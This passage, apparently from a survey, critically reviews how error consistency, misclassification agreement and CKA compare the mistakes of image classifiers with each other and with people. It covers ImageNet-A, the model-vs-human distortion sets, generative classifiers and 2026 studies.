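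$$1 - 2he(1-e).$$

With the paper's average error rate of 24.4% and agreement of 85%, $e$ is about 0.69 and $h$ about 0.35. So roughly 65% of photographs would be easy, and there would be practically none that all 66 models get wrong. In fact, all 66 models were right on only 27.8% of photographs and all were wrong on 4.7%, or about 2,350 photographs. As the researchers acknowledge, the models' mistakes on the harder photographs are related too.

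Meding and colleagues call a photograph "trivial" if the models get it right and "impossible" if they get it wrong. They compared 11 very different models, including a transformer, a network trained without labels, an adversarially trained network and CLIP. When one dissenting model was allowed, 46.0% of the ImageNet validation photographs were trivial and 11.5% were impossible. Most of the differences between the models could come only from the remaining 42.5%.

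Such photographs can produce a high EC even if two models have nothing else in common. Suppose that both models get all the trivial photographs right and all the impossible ones wrong, and that each has an independent 50% chance of being right on the rest. Their accuracy is about 67%, so chance agreement is about 56%. Their observed agreement is

$$0.460 + 0.115 + 0.425 \times 0.5 \approx 0.79,$$

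which gives an EC of about 0.52. The models respond independently to every photograph on which their answers could differ, yet the score is close to those of real networks.

MA is less sensitive to this problem. Trivial photographs don't affect it, and impossible ones raise it only if the models give the same wrong label. But they can do so for reasons unrelated to strategy, such as a mistake in the original label.

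To test their explanation, Meding and colleagues removed the trivial and impossible photographs and recalculated EC. The scores fell sharply, and many were close to 0. The researchers conclude that the mixture of images in ImageNet hides real differences between models.

Their figures also suggest that some agreement remains. In the ResNet-18 experiments, 48.2% of photographs were trivial and 14.3% impossible under a stricter standard that allowed no dissenting network. Mean accuracy was 69%. If the networks were independent on the remaining photographs, overall EC would be about 0.57. It was around 0.7, which implies an EC of about 0.3 on those photographs, so some pairs must still have agreed well above chance.

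Removing these photographs may also discard evidence of a shared strategy. Meding and colleagues identify impossible photographs by the models' failures, so the category can include clear pictures that all the models misread for the same reason. For example, if every network called a chair in a bathroom a toilet seat because of the tiles, that photograph would be removed along with pictures in which nobody could find the chair.

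Human judgments provide better evidence that the difficulty lies in the images. Nine participants saw pairs of photographs, one that every network had labelled correctly and one that every network had got wrong, and chose the one they thought was harder for a network. They were right 81% of the time on average, although some knew little about neural networks.

In a second experiment, eight people described 300 photographs. Average model accuracy was 61% on photographs that showed objects in a normal way and 34% on those that showed them in a very unusual way. It was 64% on photographs with a clear main category and 37% on those without one. Mislabelled photographs were a minor cause, and no single factor explained the difference.

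The researchers also trained networks on pure noise. The images in class $i$ consisted of random pixels with a standard deviation of $i$, so neighbouring classes became harder to tell apart as $i$ increased. They measured the difference between neighbours with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\log\frac{\sigma_{i+1}}{\sigma_i} + \frac{\sigma_i^2}{2\sigma_{i+1}^2} - \frac{1}{2},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of class $i$. The divergence between classes 90 and 91 is about 70 times smaller than that between classes 10 and 11. Networks trained on this data also agreed closely on which images they got right, so the effect doesn't depend on anything peculiar to photographs. However, any network that does well here must somehow estimate how much the pixels vary, so the experiment doesn't rule out a shared strategy.

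Both explanations may be true of the same image. Current networks may be unable to recognize an overturned chair because they all learned from photographs of upright chairs. The image would then be hard, but only for systems with that training.

### Comparing errors with internal activations

If EC can be high for networks that work differently, it would help to compare the scores with what happens inside the networks. Xu and colleagues did this on both kinds of data. Their distorted sets were 14 of the 17 subsets of model-vs-human, each with 16 classes and about 1,000 images. Their natural sets were:

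- ImageNet-A, with 7,500 photographs in 200 classes;
- MPII-Cooking, from which they used about 2,500 test clips of people preparing food, covering 87 activities;
- Epic-Kitchen, from which they used about 10,000 test clips of kitchen activities filmed from the person's own viewpoint, in 97 classes.

For the image sets, they used 13 convolutional networks, seven transformers trained on ImageNet, and other transformers trained on much larger collections. For the videos, they trained 12 other models, some of which processed a single frame while others combined information from many.

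The main measure of internal similarity was centred kernel alignment (CKA). Suppose network A processes $n$ images, and each row of the matrix $X^A$ contains its activations for one image. The matrix $K = X^A (X^A)^{T}$ then has an entry for every pair of images, which is large if the network responds to both in a similar way. Network B gives a matrix $L$ in the same manner. CKA compares the two:

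$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(KHKH)\,\mathrm{tr}(LHLH)}},$$

where $H$ subtracts the averages and $\mathrm{tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. CKA is high if the networks treat the same pairs of images as alike. They don't need to have the same number of activations, so a small network can be compared with a large one.

The researchers calculated EC, MA, CLES and CKA for every pair of models on every data set. They ranked the pairs by each score and correlated the rankings. A Spearman correlation of 1 means that two scores rank the pairs identically. The table gives some of the results. Its first row averages the figures the paper reports for each distorted set.

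| Data set | Mean accuracy | EC and MA | EC and CKA | MA and CKA | CLES and CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 distorted sets, averaged | 61% | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Colour | 98% | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Sketches | 65% | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Phase scrambling | 55% | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Uniform noise | 46% | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Stylised images | 43% | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
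| ImageNet-A | 15% | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| MPII-Cooking | 51% | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| Epic-Kitchen | 43% | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.08 |

For both kinds of data, most correlations within a data set are clearly positive, so pairs of networks with similar errors usually have similar activations too. Hard images alone can't explain the agreement between networks, because they wouldn't account for why the pairs that agree most also have similar activations.

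### Pooling data sets can reverse a correlation

The correlations usually weaken when scores from several data sets are pooled, and Xu and colleagues report that pooled correlations are substantially lower for the distorted group. Pooling reverses the sign of the correlation between EC and MA, which falls from an average of 0.52 to −0.23 on the distorted sets and from 0.72 to −0.29 on the natural ones. This pair doesn't follow the general pattern, because its correlation falls further on the natural sets. The negative correlations also contradict the paper's claim that all the measures correlate at least moderately across data sets.

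A small example shows how the sign can change. Suppose two pairs of networks have these scores on a hard data set and an easy one:

| | EC | MA |
|---|---|---|
| Hard set, less similar pair | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Hard set, more similar pair | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Easy set, less similar pair | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Easy set, more similar pair | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Within each set, the more similar pair has the higher EC and the higher MA, so the correlation is 1. Across all four rows, the correlation is −0.6, because the hard set raises EC and lowers MA for both pairs. Xu and colleagues' data have this structure. On heavily distorted images, many pairs have high EC and low MA, whereas pairs with low EC and higher MA mostly come from sets with high accuracy.

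The researchers suggest that pooling weakens correlations less on natural data because natural images are more likely to contain features close to those in the training data. But there are simpler explanations. Mean accuracy varies more across the distorted sets (37% to 98%) than across the natural ones (15% to 51%), and accuracy affects the scores in different ways. There are also only three natural sets, so a pooled correlation depends heavily on where those three happen to lie.

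### Which score reflects internal similarity best?

On ImageNet-A, EC has a correlation of 0.49 with CKA, lower than on any of the 14 distorted sets, where it ranges from 0.52 to 0.83. MA has a correlation of 0.73 with CKA on ImageNet-A, higher than on all the distorted sets except sketches and stylised images. EC has a higher correlation than MA on 12 of the 14 distorted sets, although sometimes only slightly. CLES has a correlation of 0.87 on ImageNet-A, its highest on any set.

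EC probably does badly on ImageNet-A because many of the networks get almost everything wrong. A network with 2% accuracy labels 150 of the 7,500 photographs correctly, so EC between two such networks depends on how many of those photographs both label correctly. For the same pair, MA is based on at least 7,200 photographs that both get wrong. The ResNet-50 versions used to filter the photographs get essentially none right, so their EC with any other network is close to 0, however similar their activations are.

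Unequal accuracies make this worse. The standard deviation of accuracy on ImageNet-A is 19 percentage points, larger than the mean, so a few models must do far better than the rest. If one network is right on 2% of images and another on 60%, their EC can't exceed about 0.03, and any further similarity between them can only show up in their wrong labels.

EC can miss differences between models that CKA and MA reveal. On ImageNet-A, CKA and MA were both distinctly lower for pairs of convolutional networks that included Inception-V3 than for other pairs, but EC hardly differed. Xu and colleagues conclude that Inception-V3 uses a substantially different strategy. CKA was highest between convolutional networks, lower between these and ordinary transformers, and lowest between convolutional networks and transformers trained on large collections, but in EC and MA these three groups of pairs overlapped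 considerably.

CKA is only one way to compare networks internally, and the researchers also compared confidence. A classifier assigns a probability to every label before it picks one, and they measured how similar these probabilities were for each pair of networks. The result for MA is much the same, with a correlation with similarity of confidence of 0.85 on ImageNet-A and at most 0.77 on the distorted sets. The result for EC is less robust, because its correlation is 0.60 on ImageNet-A, slightly higher than on two of the distorted sets.

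The exceptions among the distorted sets also change with the measure. With CKA, MA does better than EC on stylised images and on sketches, which are drawings rather than altered photographs. With confidence, the two exceptions are rotation and power equalisation, which replaces the strength of each spatial frequency in an image with the average over all images. The pattern for sketches and stylised images may therefore result from the choice of measure, rather than from MA working better on changes in style.

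MA is the better choice on a set like ImageNet-A, where most networks fail on most images and there are many possible labels. EC is usually at least as good on distorted images with 16 classes and moderate accuracy. MA is nearly useless on the colour set, where networks are almost always right, but EC still has a correlation of 0.62 with CKA there. CLES is a good substitute for MA if two systems haven't labelled the same images, but it fails on Epic-Kitchen, which Xu and colleagues attribute to that data set's extreme class imbalance.

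### Is distortion the reason for the difference?

The number of classes could explain much of MA's advantage on the natural sets. A network that misclassifies a distorted image has only 15 wrong labels available, so two networks may often give the same one for different reasons. ImageNet-A has 199 wrong labels for each image, so a shared wrong answer is stronger evidence that something specific misled both networks. MA corrects for matches expected by chance, but this doesn't restore the detail lost when 1,000 ImageNet labels are reduced to 16.

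Accuracy alone is a less convincing explanation. Networks classify 51% of MPII-Cooking clips correctly, close to the accuracy on several distorted sets. Yet the correlation between MA and CKA is 0.89 on MPII-Cooking, higher than on any distorted set. MPII-Cooking has 87 classes, so this fits an explanation based on the number of labels. Researchers could test this explanation by merging the 200 classes of ImageNet-A into a few broad ones and recalculating the scores.

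The video sets also require recognising actions over time, and the systems tested on them range from ordinary image networks to transformers built for video. The videos are natural in that nobody distorted them, but each system trained on clips from the same collection as the test clips, so the shift is much smaller than in ImageNet-A and perhaps almost absent. ImageNet-A is therefore the only natural set in the study that clearly tests image classifiers on shifted data.

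ImageNet-A is also unusual because it includes only photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified, which lowers accuracy and weakens EC. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried to make sure that each photograph shows an object from only one class. This probably makes MA more trustworthy on ImageNet-A than on ordinary ImageNet photographs, since two networks can't agree on a "wrong" label merely because it names a second object in the picture. Results might be quite different on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet, which nobody filtered against a network.

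The differences between the one natural image set and the 14 distorted ones could also be due to chance. If all 15 sets were interchangeable, ImageNet-A would have the lowest correlation between EC and CKA one time in 15, and it would be among the top three for MA one time in five.

The correlations are also uncertain. The study used at least 22 image models, or 231 pairs. Even if the pairs were independent, a standard 95% interval for the correlation of 0.49 would be about 0.38 to 0.58, which includes the values for uniform noise and stylised images. The true uncertainty is larger because each model appears in many pairs. The gap between EC and MA within ImageNet-A is harder to dismiss as noise. The paper describes all its correlations as significant, but this can't be right for the 0.01 on the colour set, because a correlation that small would need tens of thousands of pairs to be significant.

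A better design would use the same photographs, labels and models with and without distortion. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) does this for 500 images. For each case in which a model mislabels an undistorted image, it calculates the share of models from other families that give the same wrong answer. When that share was at least 75%, the model kept its wrong answer after one group of image changes in 61% of cases, compared with 27% when the share was at most 25%. For a more diverse group of changes, the figures were 19% and 6%.

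Mistakes that many models share on ordinary photographs are more likely to persist when the images are distorted, and they may account for part of the agreement on distorted images. According to the paper, this is only an association. The models may simply be more confident in the shared answers, some of the original labels may be wrong, and the thousands of cases come from only 500 images.

None of these comparisons shows whether the networks' shared errors on natural data are also human errors. Xu and colleagues had human answers for the distorted images but not for ImageNet-A or the two video sets, and they used CKA only to compare networks with each other. Even with human answers, EC would be of little help on ImageNet-A, because it can't exceed 0.005 between a network with 2% accuracy and a person who labels about 90% of the photographs correctly, as Hendrycks and colleagues estimate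 people do.

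## Do people and models fail on the same distorted images?

Between 2017 and 2023, researchers found that people and networks mostly make different mistakes on distorted images, although some newer models erred more like people than older ones did. In 2026, the best commercial models agreed with people about black silhouettes roughly as well as people agree with each other. These results are harder to interpret than they seem because error consistency (EC) depends partly on a model's accuracy.

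Researchers use distorted images mainly because people and networks make too few mistakes on ordinary ones. Geirhos and colleagues (2020) report that both are right about 96% of the time at sorting ImageNet photographs into 16 broad classes. At that rate, a person and a network would each mislabel about 51 of 1,280 photographs and would share only about two of these errors by chance. A few photographs with wrong or ambiguous labels could then determine the measured overlap. Distortion produces many more errors to compare. The researchers also point out that neuroscientists learned what cells in the visual system respond to by using simple bars, which aren't natural images either.

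### What happens in a trial

Most of the evidence comes from model-vs-human, a collection of images and human answers that Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues released in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021). A participant sits in a darkened room, 107 cm from a monitor. An image less than 6 cm wide appears in the centre for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask of random noise. Even when unsure, the participant must click on one of 16 classes. Five are animals (dog, cat, bird, elephant and bear), five are vehicles (car, truck, boat, bicycle and airplane), and six are everyday objects (chair, bottle, knife, clock, oven and keyboard).

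Before the experiment, each participant practises on 320 undistorted images. The screen highlights the correct class after each answer, and a beep marks mistakes. The experiment gives no feedback on individual images, but participants see their overall performance after every 80 trials and can earn a bonus of up to €15.

The short exposure and the mask are meant to make the comparison fairer. In the brain, later stages of visual processing send signals back to earlier ones, which may help with difficult images. Most of the networks only pass signals forward. The mask limits the time for feedback in the brain, so the human scores measure what people recognise at a glance, and people might do better with more time.

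The networks trained on ImageNet choose among 1,000 classes, so the researchers convert their answers into 16 broad classes. For each broad class, they average a network's probabilities over all the ImageNet classes that belong to it, such as all the breeds of dog. They take the broad class with the highest average as the network's answer. The 16 broad classes cover 227 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

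The collection has 17 data sets:

| Images | Participants per set | Trials per participant |
|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 7 | 800 |
| Stylised images | 5 | 800 |
| Line drawings made by an edge detector | 10 | 160 |
| Silhouettes | 10 | 160 |
| Cue conflict (the shape of one object with the texture of another) | 10 | 1,280 |
| Greyscale, low contrast, low-pass, high-pass, rotation, uniform noise and three "eidolon" distortions | 4 | 1,280 |
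| Phase noise, power equalisation, false colours | 4 | 1,120 |

Low-pass images are blurred, high-pass images keep only fine detail, and eidolon distortions jumble local structure. Together, the sets contain 85,120 trials by 90 participants. Everyone in an experiment saw the same images, which EC requires. The 2018 experiments on many of the same distortions had shown different images to different people, so the team had to collect new answers.

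The researchers chose to test a few people thoroughly in a laboratory, where they could control timing, contrast and viewing distance. This makes each person's results reliable but leaves few people to compare. With four participants, the human–human ceiling for a distortion is based on only six pairs of people.

### Blurred and noisy dogs

In *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, an early comparison of errors, Dodge and Karam (2017) asked 15 Mechanical Turk workers to tell apart ten dog breeds. They excluded one worker who was right on only 8% of the undistorted practice images, while the others averaged 92.9%.

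Participants first saw each test photograph with the strongest blur or noise. If they mislabelled it, they later saw a less distorted version, and so on down to the original. This order kept them from recognising a distorted picture from having already seen the clear one. They could look at example photographs of each breed while they decided, and they typically spent about six seconds on a practice image. They therefore had far more time and help than a masked 200-millisecond glimpse would give them.

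People were more accurate than all three networks on blurred and noisy images, even after Dodge and Karam had trained the networks further on the same type of distortion. To compare the mistakes, they counted how often people confused each breed with every other breed, and did the same for the networks. There was little correlation between the two sets of counts.

This result is weak evidence that people and networks find different images hard. The counts pool all photographs of a breed, so they don't show whether a person and a network failed on the same photographs. There were only 100 photographs for each type of distortion and 90 possible confusions, so a network made at most about one error per confusion, on average, at each strength. With so few errors, chance alone would keep the correlation low. Under strong distortion, the networks without further training gave nearly every image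 one of the same one or two labels, which hardly any pattern of human mistakes could match. Dodge and Karam compared people only with networks, not with each other, so we don't know how well one person's confusions would have predicted another's.

### Networks agree with each other more than with people

The 2020 study by Geirhos and colleagues compared the errors of people and convolutional networks image by image. It tested ten participants and 16 networks on each of three image types: line drawings, silhouettes and cue-conflict images. An answer to a cue-conflict image counts as correct if it names the shape, so the correct answer for a dog with the texture of a clock is "dog".

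On the cue-conflict images, the average EC was 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between ResNet-50 and people. It was slightly higher, at 0.080, between people and AlexNet, a much older network. EC between networks was far higher. The highest value in the study was 0.793, between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 on line drawings, although these networks have very different numbers of layers and patterns of connections.

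The researchers also tested CORnet-S, a brain-inspired network with feedback connections and a leading score on Brain-Score, the benchmark for resemblance to the brain. Yet its EC with people on cue-conflict images was 0.066, no better than ResNet-50's, while its EC with ResNet-50 was 0.711. Its feedback connections therefore didn't make its mistakes noticeably more like people's.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude from the low scores that people and networks very likely use different strategies. But much of the difference in EC comes from the difference in accuracy. People were right on about 78% of cue-conflict images and ResNet-50 on 18%. With these accuracies, EC can't exceed about 0.12, so ResNet-50's EC was more than half the maximum. On line drawings, people averaged 87% and ResNet-50 only 14%, which limits EC to about 0.05 and made a value near zero almost inevitable.

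The conclusion may still be right. If people recognise most line drawings and a network recognises one in seven, they are probably using different information. But the difference in accuracy already shows this, and the low error consistency adds little further evidence.

Silhouettes gave a better test because people averaged 75% correct and ResNet-50 54%, which allows an EC of up to about 0.55. They were the only one of the three altered sets on which networks with higher ImageNet accuracy also had higher EC with people, though ImageNet accuracy explained only about a quarter of the variation in EC.

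Training on stylised images also brought networks closer to people on cue-conflict images. Shape bias is the share of answers that name the shape, out of all answers that name either the shape or the texture. Across these networks, as shape bias rose from about 21% to 81%, EC with people rose from 0.07 to 0.20. The test counts shape answers as correct, so a network that names shapes more often is also more accurate, and part of the improvement may come from the higher maximum EC that this accuracy allows.

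### Accuracy caught up before agreement did

By 2021, the most accurate models did better than people on most of the 17 data sets. Geirhos and colleagues tested 52 models, including transformers, models trained without labels and models trained on much larger collections than ImageNet. Accuracy and EC improved together in some models but not in others. The table shows averages over all 17 sets, excluding undistorted images and distortions so strong that people were right less than 20% of the time.

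| Model | Training images | Accuracy | EC with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 million | 43% | 0.165 |
| ResNet-50 | 1 million | 56% | 0.208 |
| ResNet-50, strongest adversarial training | 1 million | 50% | 0.240 |
| ResNet-50, SWSL | 940 million | 68% | 0.211 |
| ResNet-101, BiT-M | 14 million | 67% | 0.252 |
| ViT-L, a transformer | 1 million | 71% | 0.222 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 71% | 0.281 |
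| Noisy Student | 300 million | 83% | 0.169 |

CLIP, which learns from web images paired with text, made the errors most similar to people's. The paper describes the remaining gap to the human–human ceiling as substantial, though it plots that ceiling without printing its value. On sketches, however, CLIP and the SWSL models, which learned partly from web images with rough labels, made errors almost as similar to people's as people's are to each other.

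Training on more data helped on average, but not reliably. The SWSL version of ResNet-50 was trained on 940 million images and was 12 points more accurate than the ordinary version, but its EC was almost the same. Noisy Student matched people on more images than any other model in the study, counting images both got right and images both got wrong, but its high accuracy alone would produce most of that agreement.

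The researchers tried to find out what made CLIP different. About 6% of ImageNet's labels are wrong, so CLIP may have learned from better labels. To test this, they used CLIP to relabel ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, but it was no closer to people than an ordinary ResNet-50. They also tested a version of CLIP built on ResNet-50 instead of a transformer, and it did poorly on distorted images. So neither the labels nor the training method was enough by itself to explain CLIP's results.

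They had more success explaining why networks agree with each other. If the training images contain misleading cues, different networks may all learn to use those cues. In that case, changing the training data should affect a network's errors more than changing its design. The table gives the EC between an ordinary ResNet-50 and two other networks.

| ResNet-50 compared with | Sketches | Stylised | Line drawings | Silhouettes | Cue conflict |
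|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, same training images | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-50 trained on stylised images | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

The prediction holds on all five sets, though barely on silhouettes. But a network trained on stylised images is probably much more accurate on such images than an ordinary ResNet-50, and that difference in accuracy would also lower the EC between the two networks. So the experiment supports the explanation but doesn't rule out an effect of accuracy.

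### Why the data sets split into two groups

Geirhos and colleagues found that the relationship between accuracy and EC depends on whether models or people are more accurate. On the five sets where people were still more accurate (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict images and low-pass images), a model's accuracy predicted its EC with people almost perfectly. On the other 12, where models were more accurate than people, EC did not rise with model accuracy and remained far below the human–human ceiling.

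The researchers infer that on the five sets, greater robustness leads to more human-like errors. The limits on EC suggest a simpler explanation for at least part of this. Suppose a person labels 75% of images correctly and a model finds exactly the same images easy and hard. If the model is less accurate than the person, it gets only the easiest of the person's images right. If it is more accurate, it gets all of them right and some harder ones too. EC then depends only on the model's accuracy:

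| Model's accuracy | EC with the person |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 75% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.27 |

EC rises until the model's accuracy matches the person's and then falls, although the model's ranking of the images by difficulty stays the same. We therefore expect EC to rise with accuracy on sets where people are more accurate than models. On sets where models are more accurate, further gains in accuracy make a high EC harder to reach, so a model's difficulty ranking could become more like people's without any increase in EC.

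But accuracy alone can't raise EC above zero, so the increase on the five sets shows that models succeed more often on images that people also recognise, though not that the relative difficulty of the images has become more similar for models and people.

Comparing models of similar accuracy helps to separate the two effects. CLIP and ViT-L are both right on about 71% of images, but CLIP's EC is 0.281 and ViT-L's is 0.222. The difference is larger between BiT-M and a wide ResNet-50 trained without labels using SimCLR. Both are right on about 67% or 68% of images, but BiT-M's EC is 0.252 and the ResNet's is 0.179.

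Even these comparisons don't fully control for accuracy, because two models with the same average accuracy can do well on different distortions. The researchers also measured the difference between each model's accuracy and people's on each data set and at each distortion strength, then averaged the squared differences. This average was 0.071 for SimCLR, 0.034 for BiT-M, 0.033 for ViT-L and 0.023 for CLIP. So the models with higher EC also matched people's accuracy more closely on the individual tests, which may partly explain their higher EC.

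### Image generators as classifiers

A model never trained to classify images set a new record for EC with people in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023). The paper tested Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Parti, which normally make pictures from text, on the same 17 image sets from model-vs-human.

Imagen and Stable Diffusion are diffusion models, which learn to restore images that have noise added to them. To classify a picture, the researchers add noise to it and ask the model to restore it as "a bad photo of a dog", then as "a bad photo of a chair", and so on through all 16 classes. The class whose restored image is closest to the original wins. If $x$ is the test image, $x_t$ its noisy version at noise level $t$, and $\tilde{x}(x_t, y, t)$ the version restored as class $y$, the chosen class is

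$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_{y}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,w_t\,\lVert x - \tilde{x}(x_t, y, t)\rVert^2\,\big],$$

where the average is over random noise and noise levels, and $w_t$ sets how much each level counts. Stable Diffusion makes the comparison on a compressed version of the image. Parti works differently and calculates directly how probable the image is for each class.

| Model | Accuracy | EC with people |
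|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 71% | 0.309 |
| CLIP | 71% | 0.281 |
| Stable Diffusion | 69% | 0.264 |
| Parti | 58% | 0.23 |
| ViT-22B, least accurate version | 64% | 0.281 |
| ViT-22B, middle version | 80% | 0.258 |
| ViT-22B, most accurate version | 84% | 0.197 |

Imagen had the highest EC, but Stable Diffusion and Parti didn't beat CLIP. Imagen's advantage of 0.028 over CLIP may not be reliable, since Klein and colleagues found overlapping intervals for neighbouring models in the 2021 ranking. Jaini and colleagues say that a substantial gap remains to the human–human ceiling, which again appears only in a plot.

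Among the three versions of ViT-22B, a transformer with 22 billion parameters, EC falls as accuracy rises. For CLIP, using 80 text prompts per class instead of one raised the same network's accuracy from 55% to 71% and its EC from 0.257 to 0.281.

All three generative models relied on shape much as people do. Imagen's shape bias was 99%, compared with an average of 96% for people. Jaini and colleagues suspected that learning to remove noise makes a model ignore fine textures, and tested this by adding similar noise to the training images of a ResNet-50. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%, and its EC from 0.21 to 0.24. When they also added noise to the test images, shape bias rose to 78% but EC fell to 0.18 and accuracy to 43%, so a strong shape bias doesn't guarantee human-like errors.

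The generative models also differ from people. All three were much worse at recognising rotated images, and Imagen did poorly on high-pass images. The study doesn't show that Imagen's score comes from its method of classification, because the models differ in size, training data and how they process text. They also received images of different sizes. Imagen's were only 64 by 64 pixels, which removes much of the fine detail.

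### Accuracy and agreement on silhouettes in 2026

*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, August 2026) tests many newer models on Gestalt grouping, the way people organise parts of an image into wholes. Its silhouette task used 80 of the 160 silhouettes in model-vs-human and the answers of the original ten participants. The study tested 45 models, including 23 commercial models from the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini families, which answered in text with one of the 16 classes.

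The average EC between two participants was 0.489, which Athreya and Malladi use as the human–human ceiling. Individual pairs ranged from 0.150 to 0.812, so some people agreed with each other much less than the best models agreed with the group. Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than people, but only four of these reached the ceiling. All four were commercial models, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest EC. The other 30 had a median EC of 78% of the ceiling. The highest scores were between 0.54 and 0.59, but because the test used only 80 images, Athreya and Malladi treat the result as a match with human–human agreement and don't claim that any model exceeded it.

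A model's accuracy only weakly predicted its agreement with people (rank correlation 0.38). In 37% of model pairs, the more accurate model had the lower EC. CLIP was about as accurate as people, and its EC almost reached the human–human ceiling. SigLIP, a newer model that also learns from images and text, was more accurate than people but shared far fewer of their errors.

Athreya and Malladi argue that this isn't an artefact of the score, because EC and accuracy can vary independently. That is only partly true, because accuracy limits how high EC can be. The participants were right on about 72% of the silhouettes, so a model that is right on more than about 89% can't reach an EC of 0.489, even if it fails only on silhouettes that nobody recognised. Some models may therefore have fallen short of the ceiling because they made too few mistakes. This can't explain differences between models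 of similar accuracy, such as the several commercial models that matched the leaders' accuracy but had lower EC.

The silhouettes and the human answers had also been public for years, so the commercial models may have been trained on some of them. A model trained on the silhouettes with their labels might classify them more accurately, but its remaining errors wouldn't obviously be more like people's errors.

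Silhouettes are also among the five sets on which better models were already approaching people in 2021. So we can't infer from the 2026 result whether the newer models agree with people on noise, low contrast or the other distortions where the gap was large. Even within the Gestalt study, the ranking of models changed considerably from task to task. Across silhouettes and three other tasks, such as picking the odd one out of three objects, pairwise rank correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.62.

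## How much does the verdict depend on which distortions are used and how strong they are?

A model can seem more or less human-like depending on which distortions researchers use and how strong they are. In a 2026 study of 31 models, convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers under mild distortion, but the reverse was true under severe distortion. In another 2026 study, slightly blurring the test images made an existing model's errors considerably more like people's. Some standard distortions may also have become easier for models trained on web images, because their training data already includes many blurred and noisy photographs.

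### A common scale of difficulty

Distortions have no common unit of strength. Blur is set as a width in pixels and contrast as a percentage. Hendrycks and Dietterich handled this by dividing a model's error rates by AlexNet's, but that makes the scale depend on the peculiarities of one network. Xu and colleagues (2026) use human accuracy instead. For each of 65 combinations of distortion and strength, which they call conditions, from the model-vs-human data, they measure how much less accurate people are than on undistorted images.

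They first convert each participant's accuracy $a$ into a logit:

$$l = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

Accuracies on undistorted images bunch up just below 100%, and the logit spreads them into a roughly normal distribution. The score for a condition is then an effect size called Glass's delta:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_d - \bar{l}_{ud}}{s_{ud}}.$$

Here $\bar{l}_d$ is the mean logit on the distorted images, and $\bar{l}_{ud}$ and $s_{ud}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the logits on undistorted images. The formula divides by the standard deviation on undistorted images only, because people differ more from one another on some distortions, and including that larger spread would make those distortions look milder than they are.

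The 28 undistorted results have a mean of 2.14, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%, and a standard deviation of 0.28. Suppose people are right on 60% of the images in some condition. The logit is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, so the score is $(0.41-2.14)/0.28$, or about −6.2. Other accuracies convert as follows:

| Human accuracy | Score |
|---|---|
| 90% | +0.2 |
| 80% | −2.7 |
| 60% | −6.2 |
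| 30% | −10.7 |
| 6.25% (guessing among 16 classes) | −17.3 |

Every condition has the same $\bar{l}_{ud}$ and $s_{ud}$, so the scale ranks the conditions as their mean logits would. It also makes very different distortions comparable. For example, one setting each of blur, high-pass filtering and the eidolon distortion (which jumbles local structure) are about equally hard for people, although the images look nothing alike. The scores are somewhat noisy because most conditions have only four participants. If people vary as much on distorted images as on undistorted ones, chance differences between participants would typically move a score by about half a unit.

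Xu and colleagues then fitted a mixture of normal distributions to the scores. The best fit had four groups, which they call reference, near-OOD, far-OOD and extreme-OOD. The reference group contains undistorted and barely distorted images. Near-OOD images lower human accuracy moderately, and far-OOD images lower it a lot. People do no better than chance on the extreme-OOD group, which contains 11 of the 65 conditions. The far-OOD group is the least distinct, probably because few of the original experiments used distortion strengths in that range. Other strengths might therefore have produced different boundaries between the groups.

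The study places no natural-shift data set on its scale, so we can't tell whether an overturned chair in a bathroom is about as hard for people as a mild blur or a severe one. In principle, researchers could add such a data set, because the formula needs only human accuracies, but they would have to collect those with the same 16 classes and brief viewing time. The closest images to a natural shift in the study are sketches, on which people did not do significantly worse than on undistorted photographs.

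### Difficulty and human errors

Xu and colleagues also used the scale to study which wrong answers people give. They calculated the class-level error distance (CLED) between pairs of conditions. This distance is small if people confuse the same classes in both conditions. They then checked whether errors are more similar between conditions that share a distortion type, such as blur, or between conditions that share a level of difficulty.

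Difficulty mattered more than the type of distortion. The distance between conditions was 0.60 standard deviations lower when they had the same difficulty than when they differed in difficulty (a Cohen's d of −0.60), but only 0.16 standard deviations lower when they had the same type of distortion. So people's confusions on mildly blurred images may resemble those on mildly noisy images more than those on heavily blurred ones.

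Part of this difference may come from CLED's prior, which adds eight imaginary errors per true class when there are 16 labels. If four participants each see ten images of a class and are 85% accurate, they make only about six real errors in total. The imaginary errors would then outnumber the real ones and make any two mild conditions look alike. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that chance may explain some of the similarity among mild conditions, because people make so few errors there. Among severe conditions, where people make many errors, some with the same type of distortion did cluster together.

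Agreement between people also changes as images get harder. Under mild distortion, error consistency (EC) between people is about the same for most distortion types, and misclassification agreement (MA) is fairly high. The researchers suggest that mild distortion makes some images ambiguous in a way that leads several people to the same wrong answer. As distortion becomes severe, EC falls gradually and MA falls faster, so people who misclassify the same image are less likely to give it the same wrong label.

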